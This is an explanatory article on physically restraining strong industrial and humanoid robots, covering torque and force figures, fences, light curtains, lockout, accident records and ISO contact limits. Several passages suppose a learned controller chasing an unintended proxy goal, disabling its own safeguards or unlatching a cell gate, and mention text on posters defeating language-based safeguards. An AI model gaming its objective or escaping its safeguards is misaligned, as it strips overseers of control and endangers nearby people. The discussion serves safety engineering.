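# Restraining robots that are stronger than people: barriers, hardware limits and their alternatives

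## Robot strength and the means of restraining it

For decades, most strong robots were arms bolted to factory floors, and factories kept people away from them with fences. Fences work less well for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape (usually two arms, and either two legs or a wheeled base), because their makers want them to work next to people in warehouses and later in homes. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes models approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers told the newspaper they knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. Restraining such a robot means keeping it from injuring anyone even when something goes wrong with the robot or the people who run it. The difficulty depends first on the robot's strength, a term that covers several quantities that do not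 rise together.

### Torque, force, speed, mass and energy

Robot makers often publish torque, the turning effort of a joint in newton-metres (N·m), which can be compared directly with human strength. *Establishing Reference Values for Isometric Knee Extension and Flexion Strength* (Šarabon, Kozinc and Perman, 2021) pooled 411 studies in which people strained against a fixed measuring device. With the knee about half bent, men trying to straighten it produced an average of 3.19 N·m per kilogram of body weight, and women 2.38. Older men averaged 1.95 and older women 1.52. An average 80 kg man therefore produces about 255 N·m.

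The Chinese maker Unitree rates the knee of its G1, a humanoid that weighs about 35 kg and stands 1.32 m tall, at a maximum torque of 90 N·m, or 120 N·m in the EDU version. Per kilogram, that is ordinary human strength, but the G1 weighs less than half as much as the man. Unitree's H2 Plus weighs about 70 kg and reaches 360 N·m at its strongest leg joint, or 5.1 N·m per kilogram. The comparison with people somewhat overstates the H2 Plus's relative strength, because its figure is a momentary peak and most of the human studies measured efforts lasting three to five seconds.

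A person in contact with the robot feels force, measured in newtons (N); ten newtons is roughly the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. Force at the hand equals torque divided by the distance from joint to hand. The H2 Plus has arm joints of up to 120 N·m and an arm 0.69 m long, so with the arm straight the hand presses with at most about 174 N, minus whatever the joint uses to hold up the arm. That agrees roughly with the arm's stated peak load of 15 kg. With the hand 0.3 m from the joint, the same motor can deliver 400 N, so a single figure for "arm strength" means little without the posture.

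A working man's grip, however, is stronger than that of the H2 Plus's optional hands, which close with 150 N. *Normative reference values of the handgrip strength for the Portuguese workers* gives averages for men of about 40 to 63 kilograms-force (400 to 620 N), depending on age and height. The two measurements were probably not made the same way, but the gap is wide enough to support the comparison.

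How hard a person or robot can push depends on the floor as much as on muscles or motors. In a study for the US Air Force, *Horizontal Static Forces Exerted by Men Standing in Common Working Positions* (Kroemer and Robinson, 1971), 28 men pushed against a panel while standing on surfaces of different slipperiness. A man with nothing to brace against can push only until his shoes slip, which happens when the push exceeds the coefficient of friction times the force pressing his shoes to the floor. For an 80 kg man and a coefficient of 0.6 (leather on linoleum, in their tests), the limit is about 470 N. On polished steel, with a coefficient of 0.3, it is half that. The same limit applies to a legged robot, so a 35 kg G1 on that linoleum would slide at about 206 N however strong its motors are. These figures are estimates, because someone who pushes slightly upwards presses his feet down harder,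 and Kroemer and Robinson found that body weight was a poor predictor of how hard a given man pushed. A workplace fact sheet from BHHC gives a figure of up to 675 N for a worker braced against a firm structure behind him, and a robot with its foot against a wall would also be able to push harder.

Friction does not limit how hard a bolted arm can push. FANUC's *M-2000iA/2300*, a factory arm that can pick up an entire car, carries 2,300 kg, which weighs about 22,600 N, nearly fifty times the man's push on linoleum. But its base joint turns at no more than 20 degrees a second, according to FANUC's datasheet, *M-2000iA/2300* (2019). At the arm's full reach of 3.73 m, that moves the load at 1.3 m/s, a walking pace.

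Speed and moving mass matter most when a robot hits someone. The robot's kinetic energy, in joules (J), is half its moving mass times the square of its speed, so a lighter robot can carry more energy than a heavier one if it moves fast enough. Unitree's G1 brochure (2025) lists a speed of 2 m/s, which gives 70 J for a mass of 35 kg. The 47 kg H1, which Unitree lists at 3.3 m/s, carries about 256 J.

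Collaborative arms, which are meant for work beside people, are at the low end of the strength range. FANUC's run from the CRX-5iA to the CRX-30iA. If the number gives the load in kilograms, as it does for the car-lifting arm, a fit adult can lift as much as the strongest of them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, defines a still weaker group, Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the three conditions for it: moving parts of 10 kg or less, a top speed of 250 mm/s or less, and a maximum force of 50 N or less. All other industrial robots are Class II. If the base moves, its mass counts too, so nearly all mobile robots are Class II. A G1 would have more than three times the mass allowed in Class I.

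| Machine | Moving mass | Speed | Strongest leg joint | Push or load | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, walking | 80 kg | 1.5 m/s | about 255 N·m | about 470 N on linoleum | 90 J |
| Class I robot at its limits (Ferraro and colleagues) | 10 kg | 0.25 m/s | no legs | 50 N | 0.3 J |
| G1 (Unitree) | 35 kg | 2 m/s | 90–120 N·m | 2–3 kg per arm | 70 J |
| H2 Plus (Unitree) | 70 kg | 1.5 m/s (assumed) | 360 N·m | 7 kg per arm, 15 kg at peak | 79 J |
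| M-2000iA/2300 (FANUC) | 2,300 kg (load only) | 1.3 m/s | no legs | 2,300 kg | about 2,000 J |

### An example robot

Later calculations use an illustrative humanoid that weighs 80 kg, walks on two legs at 1.5 m/s and has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. These figures are realistic. Mint gives the same weight for the two-legged 4NE1 made by the German company Neura Robotics, and 0.9 m is about half the height of an H2 Plus.

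This robot has 90 J of kinetic energy when it walks, the same as a man of equal weight walking at the same speed. But the man is soft and tends to pull back when he bumps into someone. A robot made of metal and hard plastic yields only if its designers gave it joints that give way under force, or sensors and software that make it respond to contact.

A falling robot is a greater hazard than a walking one. An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor stores 80 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 706 J, nearly eight times the energy of the walk. A fall releases most of this energy; the rest remains because the body's thickness keeps its centre of mass off the floor. A robot can also fall without a working motor. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

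### Four reasons a robot may need restraining

The simplest reason a robot may need restraining is a fault, such as a broken part, a sensor that sends false readings or a program crash. Neura's founder gives the example of a knee joint that stops responding. An operator's mistake is different because the robot does exactly what it was told, as when someone enters the wrong speed or starts the work cycle while a colleague is still inside the cell.

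In the third case, a person wants the harm or does not care about it. That person may be the owner or someone who has hijacked the robot. Unitree asks its customers to refrain from "dangerous modifications", but this does not stop anyone willing to ignore the request. The Robot Report notes that the 2025 revision of the industrial standard adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. An attacker may not need access to the robot's computer, however. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research lab for physical AI safety, cite trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags got past safeguards that rely on language.

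The last reason is that a controller may pursue something its operators did not want. This can happen with learned controllers, which are control software trained on data and whose behaviour nobody can fully list in advance. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for the task, and the software may become good at the stand-in in a way nobody intended. Alt and colleagues argue that robots add a further difficulty, because a robot with capable hands can reach its own body and might remove its hardware safeguards. They cite no robot that has done this. Faults and mistakes are more routine engineering problems, and they receive more research. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

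The distinction matters because a measure that works well against one cause of harm can do nothing against another. A password on the control tablet keeps strangers out but doesn't help when the robot's knee joint breaks. A speed limit in software catches an operator's mistake in typing too large a number, but a hijacker who can rewrite the software can remove the limit. A stop button helps against a fault if someone nearby sees the trouble in time, but a person misusing the robot will not press it. Even a robot too weak to bruise anyone can hand a knife to a toddler. Alt and colleagues use this example to illustrate harm that existing standards, which focus on impact, do not cover.

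### Six means of restraint

Separation keeps people and robot apart, with a fence or with sensors that stop the machine when someone approaches. Limits on the body make the robot light, slow or weak enough not to injure a person on contact. Cutting the power removes the motors' energy supply. Physical restraint holds, blocks or overpowers a robot that has not stopped. Software safeguards program the robot to block, slow or stop dangerous actions. Economic incentives, such as liability and insurance, make the robot's maker or owner pay for harm, to encourage them to use the other five methods.

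Most installations combine several means of restraint, and engineers still have to ask how reliable each one is. Humanoid robots from the American company Agility already work in an auto-parts factory, inside a Plexiglas cage.

### Safety functions and performance levels

A safety function is a part of a machine's control system that exists only to prevent one defined kind of harm. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) presents one for a G1 humanoid that moves small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone walking through, covers the open side. If anything breaks the beams or someone presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a balanced standstill. It may not move again until an operator resets the system by hand.

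Engineers grade such a function by its performance level (PL), from a to e, where e is the strictest. The grade expresses how rarely the function fails dangerously, meaning that it does not work when someone needs it. To determine the grade, engineers calculate the probability of a dangerous failure per hour from how much redundancy the circuit has, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of those failures the circuit detects, and how well it resists a single cause that disables both channels at once.

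The safety functions of a Class II robot must usually meet PL d. According to Ferraro and colleagues, one way to do so in the new edition is to keep the probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that limit, one robot would have a dangerous failure about once every 2.3 million hours, or some 260 years of continuous running, while 10,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would have about 18 a year. Such a failure can injure someone only if a person needs the safety function before the fault is noticed and repaired, but the requirement still seems less excessive for a fleet than for one machine.

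Class I robots need only PL b, which a designer can reach with a single circuit and no self-monitoring, so these weak robots can use cheaper electronics. But where two parts of a safety function work in series and only their levels are known, the whole function is rated no higher than the lower level. The builder of the complete machine therefore cannot raise a PL b stop inside the robot to PL d by putting better parts around it.

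IBF Solutions lists default performance levels (PL) from the part of the standard that covers complete installations. A protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers automatically, needs PL d, as does the function that holds a robot to reduced speed. The emergency stop needs only PL c. This lower level fits with the way Ding and colleagues treat the emergency stop button, as a supplement to the light curtain, which works even if nobody notices the danger.

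None of these defaults applies to robots in the home. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. An ISO panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028 for robots that can lose their balance, according to Mint.

### Why independence matters

Engineers prefer a safety function that does not depend on the controller it guards against. The G1 at Siemens also had an onboard laser scanner and a program that stopped the robot in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this obstacle stop out of their safety case because nobody had established its performance level or its independence. It may work nearly every time, but it runs on the robot, so anything that corrupts the robot's software could also disable it.

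All four reasons for restraint favor safeguards outside the controller, the last two most strongly. An intruder who takes over the controller also takes over every safeguard inside it, and a learned controller with an unwanted aim would control its own safeguards. An engineer can also list the ways a relay fails and count how often each occurs, which nobody can do for a large neural network. The Class I rule follows the same reasoning, requiring manufacturers to classify an arm by what its hardware could do, without counting any limit set by the control system.

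A safety system that works independently of the robot's other software has less information to act on. The light curtain at Siemens, for example, stops the work whether a person or the robot itself has crossed the beams. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia argued to the Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must communicate often, so that the robot stops when conditions are unsafe and otherwise keeps working. The safety system can do this and remain independent as long as it can still stop the robot on its own. That is hard to achieve with a two-legged robot. Ding and colleagues used certified parts to build detection and logic that can sit outside the robot, but the balanced standstill these parts command still depends on the robot's own balancing software, which has no performance level.

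## Separating people from the robot with fences and sensors

A fence is about as independent as a safeguard can be, because it does not rely on the robot's software. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, it also costs little compared with the machine inside it, as Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* points out. But the fence has to be in the right place, and people have to get past it to load parts, clear jams and make repairs. Most of the work in designing a robot cell, the protected area around a robot, goes into these two problems.

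### Working out where the robot can go

The design of fences and sensors starts with the robot's reach. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US workplace safety regulator's manual for its inspectors, defines several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everywhere the arm, its tool and the part it holds could reach. A panel that sticks out half a metre past the gripper adds half a metre to the reach. The operating space is the smaller volume the robot uses when it runs its program.

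An engineer cannot rely on the program to keep the arm in its operating space, because a fault or a mistyped coordinate could send it anywhere within reach. Something else has to limit the motion, and the volume the arm can still reach is called the restricted space. The fence maker Axelent lists three ways to do this: hard stops, which are blocks or pins that a joint runs into; external switches, which detect that a joint has turned too far; and safety-rated software, rated PL d or higher, which monitors the robot's position and stops it at a boundary. According to ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells*, collision sensors qualify only if they are designed and tested for this purpose, so a robot's ordinary collision detection does not count.

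Software limits are easy to change when the job changes, but the arm travels past the limit before it stops, so the restricted space must include that extra distance. An arm whose tip moves at 1.3 m/s and brakes evenly over half a second travels another third of a metre. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, notes that fairground rides built on robot arms usually have mechanical stops, because guaranteeing a repeatable stopping distance through the control system takes great effort.

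The fence goes outside the restricted space. Axelent recommends 120 to 200 mm between that space and the outer face of the fence, depending on the mesh size, so that a finger pushed through the mesh can't reach the robot. The fence also has to stop people from climbing over it or crawling under it. Rockford Systems, a supplier of machine guards, cites a 1999 US standard that specifies a height of 60 inches (1.5 m) and a gap of 12 inches at the floor, and a stricter Canadian standard of 72 inches (1.8 m) with a 6-inch gap.

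### Whether a fence is meant to hold the robot in

An ordinary fence is "meant to keep people out, not the robot in," as Axelent puts it. *Machine guarding requirements for robot cells* compares the fence to the housing of a machine tool, which can catch a flying fragment up to a certain weight and speed but cannot hold back a runaway axis.

According to ABB, the standard for guards, ISO 14120, gives only one energy figure for testing a fence, 115 J, which represents a person walking into it. The load on FANUC's car-lifting arm has about 2,000 J of energy at full reach, about seventeen times as much. Some customers ask for "robot-safe" fences that have withstood 2,000 J or more in tests. Axelent considers this a misconception and tells them to limit the robot's motion instead. Axelent sells fences and has little commercial reason to talk customers out of stronger ones, so its advice deserves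 some trust.

The fence has to contain anything the robot throws. ABB's *Product manual* (2015) for the IRB 2600 arm tells installers to choose a fence that can withstand the impact of a load dropped or released at maximum speed, and to allow for a rotating tool breaking apart.

Rockford Systems seems to disagree with the fence makers, writing that the 2012 US robot standard requires perimeter guards to "contain" the robot. But "contain" may mean only that the fence must surround it. An earlier edition of the international standard, as quoted by Axelent, allowed a fence to serve as the limit on a robot's motion, but described this as "normally practicable only" in some cases. An engineer who wants the fence to hold the robot therefore has to show that the particular fence can stop the particular robot, because the standard strength test doesn't establish this.

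The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets requirements for establishing a restricted space, limiting the robot's motion, safeguarding the perimeter, keeping minimum distances and preventing anyone from being trapped inside. A fence is one way to meet them, but light curtains, scanners or the robot's own safety functions can protect a cell instead, according to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, a guide to the new edition from Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms. The company says the part of the standard for robot makers now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. European standards bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition.

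### Gates, openings and repairs

People enter a fenced cell through a gate with an interlock, a device that stops the robot when the gate opens. Hyundai Robotics' *Installing the Safety Guard* tells installers to wire the gate so that opening it turns off the motors and leaves the brakes holding the arm. Closing the gate must not start the robot again, because someone may still be inside. The operator has to press a reset button, which should be outside the cell with a clear view of the interior.

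Fortress Safety's *How Presence Sensing Devices can Protect Employees when Collaborating with Robots* recommends gates with locks and personnel keys for large cells, where no single spot gives a clear view of the whole cell. A worker entering the cell takes a key from the lock and carries it, and the robot cannot restart until the key is back in the lock. The lock can also hold the gate shut until the robot has stopped, which matters if the robot takes longer to stop than a person takes to reach it.

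Parts need a way in and out too, often on a conveyor. A light curtain across the opening stops the robot when something interrupts a beam. A laser scanner does the same for an area of floor, and a pressure-sensitive mat reacts to a footstep. To let boxes through without stopping the robot, the engineer has to mute the light curtain, suspending it briefly while other sensors confirm that a box is passing. A person who walks in close behind the box may then go unnoticed. A light curtain also can't detect someone who has already passed through it and is standing inside, so the cell needs a manual reset or a second sensor that covers the interior.

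Before repairing a robot, workers need to lock it out, not just open the gate. In a lockout, the worker shuts the machine down, disconnects its energy supply and puts a padlock on the disconnect switch. Each person who works inside adds their own lock and keeps the key. The worker must also release or block stored energy, which OSHA says may remain in capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders, and then try to start the machine to check that it won't run. A federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires US employers to follow this procedure.

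Some jobs, such as teaching the robot a new path, need the power on. For these, the worker switches the robot to manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 mm/s, and holds a three-position enabling device. The robot moves only while the worker keeps the device in its middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or clenches their hand in fright. At 250 mm/s, the robot travels 12.5 cm in the half second that a startled person might need to react.

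### How far away a sensor must be

A light curtain gives no protection if a person can walk through it and reach the robot before the robot stops. Engineers calculate the minimum distance with a formula that Fortress Safety gives as:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance from the sensor to the hazard. K is the speed at which a person, or a part of the body, approaches. T is the total stopping time, from when someone interrupts the sensor to when the robot stands still, so it includes the delays of the sensor and the control system as well as the braking. C is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before the sensor responds.

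The usual value of K for a walking person is 1.6 m/s. With a total stopping time of 0.5 s, the distance is 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8 m, plus C. With 1.5 s, it is 2.4 m plus C. If the beams are so far apart that someone can put an arm 0.85 m through them undetected, C is 0.85 m and the two distances become 1.65 m and 3.25 m. Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 16 cm to the distance on every side that sensors protect, which is one reason factories with little space still build fences.

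The calculated safety distance is accurate only if the stopping time is. A heavier load or worn brakes can lengthen the stopping time after the engineer has installed the sensor, so OSHA advises employers to check the stopping performance and the safety distances periodically. The formula also assumes that people walk. If a robot needs 1.5 s to stop, someone running at 3 m/s from 2.4 m away would reach it in 0.8 s, while it was still moving.

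### Distances that change as people move

With a fixed sensor line, the robot stops whenever anyone crosses, even if the robot is at the far end of the cell and moving slowly. Speed and separation monitoring avoids many of these stops. Sensors track how far people are from the robot, and the control system repeatedly compares this distance with the protective separation distance, the minimum needed for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. OSHA describes a simple version in which the robot slows down when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. More elaborate systems recalculate that minimum continuously, and the robot may also turn away from the person.

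The robot may also be moving toward the person, so calculating the minimum distance between them takes more terms than the calculation for a light curtain. The minimum is the sum of the distance the person covers until the robot has stopped, the distance the robot covers before it begins to brake, the braking distance, the intrusion distance C and an allowance for errors in measuring both positions. ISO's rules for this distance are now a binding part of the standard.

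Suppose a wheeled robot moves towards a person at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and brakes evenly over 0.8 s. In that second the person walks 1.6 m, while the robot rolls 0.3 m before it brakes and 0.6 m while braking. The required gap is 2.5 m, plus C and the allowance for errors. If the robot has already slowed to 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops within 0.47 s of detecting the person, and the gap shrinks to about 0.9 m plus the same additions. A robot that slows down early can therefore keep working with people fairly close by.

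Relying on sensors makes safety depend on more equipment. OSHA points out that a robot that relies on low speed for safety also needs a safety function that checks the speed. The sensors have to detect every person, including one crouching behind a pallet. Sensors in the building can supplement those on the robot. Mint reports that Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, combines information from several sources so that a humanoid can detect a person's location and pose. Hackaday describes a different method, which Amazon tested in 2019, in which warehouse workers wear a device that alerts nearby robots. This works even if a shelf blocks a camera's view, but it doesn't protect a visitor who isn't wearing the device.

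OSHA notes that many installations combine distance monitoring with power and force limiting, which keeps any contact below set limits for the human body. The robot works fast while nobody is near, and when someone approaches, it slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

### How separation has failed

The first known robot-related death in the United States happened at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979. According to Hackaday, the automated inventory system was not working properly, and someone asked Robert Williams, aged 25, to fetch parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. The plant had a procedure for taking the machines out of service, but nobody had taught it to Williams. His task took him within reach of a powered robot,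 and he broke through no barrier to get there.

In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, went to repair a robot inside a fence that cut the robot's power when unhooked. He jumped over the fence instead, accidentally set the robot in motion, and its arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to work the controls, or that opening the fence would have stopped the robot.

A barrier too close to a robot can become the surface that the robot crushes someone against. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, bypassing the interlocked gate, and the rear end of the robot trapped him against a steel safety bar. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* says that he had worked in die-casting for 15 years and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before. OSHA lists a very similar accident and names a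 badly placed post as a possible cause. An OSHA presentation describes another case in which a robot pinned a worker against a guardrail.

A failed shutdown led to an injury at Tesla's factory in Austin in 2021. *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding* (Ivanova, 2023) relays an account that the news site The Information attributed to two unnamed witnesses. An engineer was working on three robots and did not realise that only two were off. The third pinned him against a surface, drawing blood from his back and arm, until a colleague pressed an emergency stop. Tesla did not comment to Ivanova, but it had reported to the county that a robot had cut a worker. A proper lockout includes trying to start each machine, which would have revealed that the third robot was still on.

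These cases became known because they were striking, so they may not be typical. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance for 17 of these people, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A full lockout seems most like a waste of time for short, unplanned jobs like these.

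Layne did not count how often people had bypassed a barrier. Ten of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain, but the true number may be higher because some descriptions are very brief, and a mention of a cage does not show how the person got in. DGUV lists bypassed safeguards among the causes of German accidents without giving their share. Of the four people in the cases above, two had gone around a barrier and two were where their work required them to be. All four were within reach of a robot that still had power. Layne describes further deaths that fit this pattern, including one in which a moulding machine started its cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.

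Higher fences would probably have stopped Urada and the die-casting operator, but they would not have helped people who had a reason to be inside. For conventional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the rules for guarded areas, especially complete shutdown and lockout during any non-routine work. In its list of causes, OSHA describes overfamiliarity with the machine as the most common problem and also mentions pressure to restart production, which suggests why these rules are hard to enforce. A gate that is quick to use and makes restarting easy may therefore prevent more bypassing than another half metre of fence, though none of these sources tests that.

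Few accidents are recorded for the number of robots in use. The 41 deaths Layne counted amount to about 1.6 a year, and the rate barely changed while annual installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. In Germany, recorded accidents fell between 2005 and 2012, according to DGUV, while the number of robots rose from 126,000 to about 162,000. These figures are consistent with fences working well but don't prove that they do, because other safety measures improved over the same years. The counts also depend on what people call a robot. Before Layne's study, according to the trade magazine EHS Today, researchers at the same US institute had identified at least 61 deaths over a shorter period, from 1992 to 2015. Non-fatal injuries are more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009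 and 2019.

In at least one case, described by the trade magazine ISHN, a woman was killed when a robot entered the area where she was working. A lawsuit claimed that several safety mechanisms had failed, and it remained unclear how the robot got there. This is rare for a bolted arm, because its fixed base limits how far it can reach.

### Robots that can walk to the gate

A mobile robot has no such limit. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, and 23 of them involved mobile robots, which mostly broke legs and feet. Hard stops on the joints can limit how far a humanoid's arm swings but not where the humanoid walks. Only the walls confine it unless software certified for that purpose keeps it in its area.

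The fence then has to hold the robot back, which fence makers say it is not meant to do. The example humanoid's kinetic energy at a walk is 90 J, below the 115 J of the strength test, but a fall releases several times as much. If the robot toppled against the fence, only part of that energy would reach it, but that part could still be well above 115 J. A robot can also lean on the panel or walk into it repeatedly. A light curtain does not hold anything back, so a legged robot behind one needs extra space in case it falls. A robot 1.8 m tall that falls at the edge of its area can land with its head up to 1.8 m outside. With a stopping time of 1.5 s, the separation distance would therefore grow from 2.4 m plus C to 4.2 m plus C.

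The 2025 ISO standard is of little help here because it excludes hazards that arise from the mobility of a robot on a mobile platform. David Brandt, technology chief of Universal Robots, describes the same exclusion in the part for robot makers in Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026). His company sells arms that compete with humanoids, but the published scope supports his claim.

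A robot with hands can open gates that engineers designed on the assumption that only people would open them. The interlock still commands a stop, but the robot takes time to stop moving. At 1.5 m/s it covers as much as 0.75 m in half a second, enough to put it in the doorway, and a legged robot may then fall through. A simple latch is therefore not enough. The cell also needs a way out for anyone trapped inside, but a robot with good hands can use the same handle. One solution is a release that first stops the robot and unlocks the gate only once it is still. The reset button also has to be out of the robot's reach, including over the top of the fence, since a robot as tall as a man can reach over a barrier 1.5 m high.

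A robot might unlatch the gate if a hijacker controlled it, or if its learned controller had come to treat the gate as an obstacle to its task. A mechanical fault such as a broken knee will not cause this. None of the accidents described here involved a robot that let itself out, so the danger is inferred from what such machines can do.

Lockout also changes because a humanoid carries its own battery. A factory arm draws its power through a cable, and the worker can padlock the switch outside the fence. With a humanoid, someone has to approach the robot to disconnect the battery, unless the maker provides a remote power cutoff that the worker can lock and test.

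Given these gaps, the Plexiglas cage around Agility's Digit humanoids in the auto-parts factory makes sense, at least until the standard for robots that can lose their balance appears. Brandt estimates that a safety function to prevent falls would need at least PL c even in controlled surroundings, and PL e in more complex ones. He adds that few makers, if any, publish credible figures for stability. As long as the cage keeps people out of falling range, the factory does not have to prove that Digit will stay on its feet. It relies on a barrier and an interlocked gate, and engineers know how to assess the reliability of both. But the cage also removes the main attraction of a humanoid, because nobody can work next to a Digit or hand it a part while it is running.

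## Limiting the force, speed and mass of the robot's body

People who work beside a robot or hand it parts will eventually bump into it. Engineers can accept such contact if the robot's body is too light, slow or weak to hurt anyone. To use this approach, called power and force limiting, they must know how much each part of the human body can tolerate and build a robot that stays below those limits.

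### How much contact people can tolerate

The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted these limits unchanged in Annex M of Part 2, which covers complete installations. The new edition uses the term "collaborative" only for applications, not for robots. Zanella and colleagues see a real risk that users will believe some arms are safe by design and neglect other precautions. Since 7 September 2026, builders in the EU who follow the new edition have been legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

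The limits distinguish clamping from brief impact. In clamping, the robot presses a body part against something solid and the person cannot move away. In a brief impact, which lasts less than half a second, the body part can recoil. For most of the body, the limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for clamping. These values are a selection from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), whose table of limits is the one in ISO/TS 15066:

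| Body region | Clamping force | Brief impact force | Clamping pressure | Stiffness of the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no higher value | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | no higher value | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
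| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 60 N/mm |

A contact must stay below both the force limit and the pressure limit. A broad, padded surface reaches the force limit first, while an edge reaches the pressure limit first. An edge pressing on half a square centimetre of the breastbone exerts 120 N/cm² at a force of 60 N. Zanella and colleagues suggest raising the force limit in proportion to the contact area, so that twice the area would allow twice the speed. DGUV's rules do not permit this, because a large, soft surface can still overload deeper tissue or knock the person over.

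The table makes no extra allowance for a brief blow to the head. DGUV also wants the workplace laid out so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways, and says that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. An engineer can arrange this for an arm on a workbench, but it is harder for a humanoid, which walks around with its hands at about the height of a small child's head.

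The pressure limits and the force limits come from different evidence. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. Each limit is the third quartile, the pressure at which about three in four participants had begun to feel pain. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even injuries rated as minor on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which car-safety engineers use.

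Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that nobody had verified the limits in experiments on people. This is accurate for the force limits and the stiffness values, but too sweeping for the pressure limits, given the Mainz study. To replace the limits, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF struck and pinched more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and a pressing device between 2015 and 2019. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, also call most of the existing limits preliminary. The 2025 standard nevertheless kept the old numbers.

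A separate ISO committee has drafted much stricter limits for machines in general. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025) allows a clamping pressure of 28 N/cm² for contacts that may happen often, and 54 N/cm² for those that happen to the same person at most once a day. Even the higher limit is less than half of what the robot standard allows on the breastbone. After a vote, ISO sent the draft back to the committee, but other specialists might consider the robot standard's limits too generous.

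### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

A robot's controller can control the robot's speed but cannot predict how hard a collision will be. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts force limits into speed limits, using a simple model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring.

Suppose a robot of mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a resting body part of mass m_H. The spring compresses until both move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Conservation of momentum gives this common speed as v × m_R / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy that remains at that moment from the robot's original energy leaves

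½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. The missing energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μ × k)

Zanella and colleagues stress that the formula holds whether or not the robot and the person bounce apart, because the harm depends on the greatest compression, which occurs before any rebound.

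The masses in the formula are effective masses, the share of the robot's or person's mass that takes part in the collision. The specification sets the forearm's effective mass at 2 kg, more than its actual 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm moves with it. The figure for a standing person's thigh is 75 kg because a leg that carries the body can't recoil. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists 40 kg for the chest and 4.4 kg for the skull.

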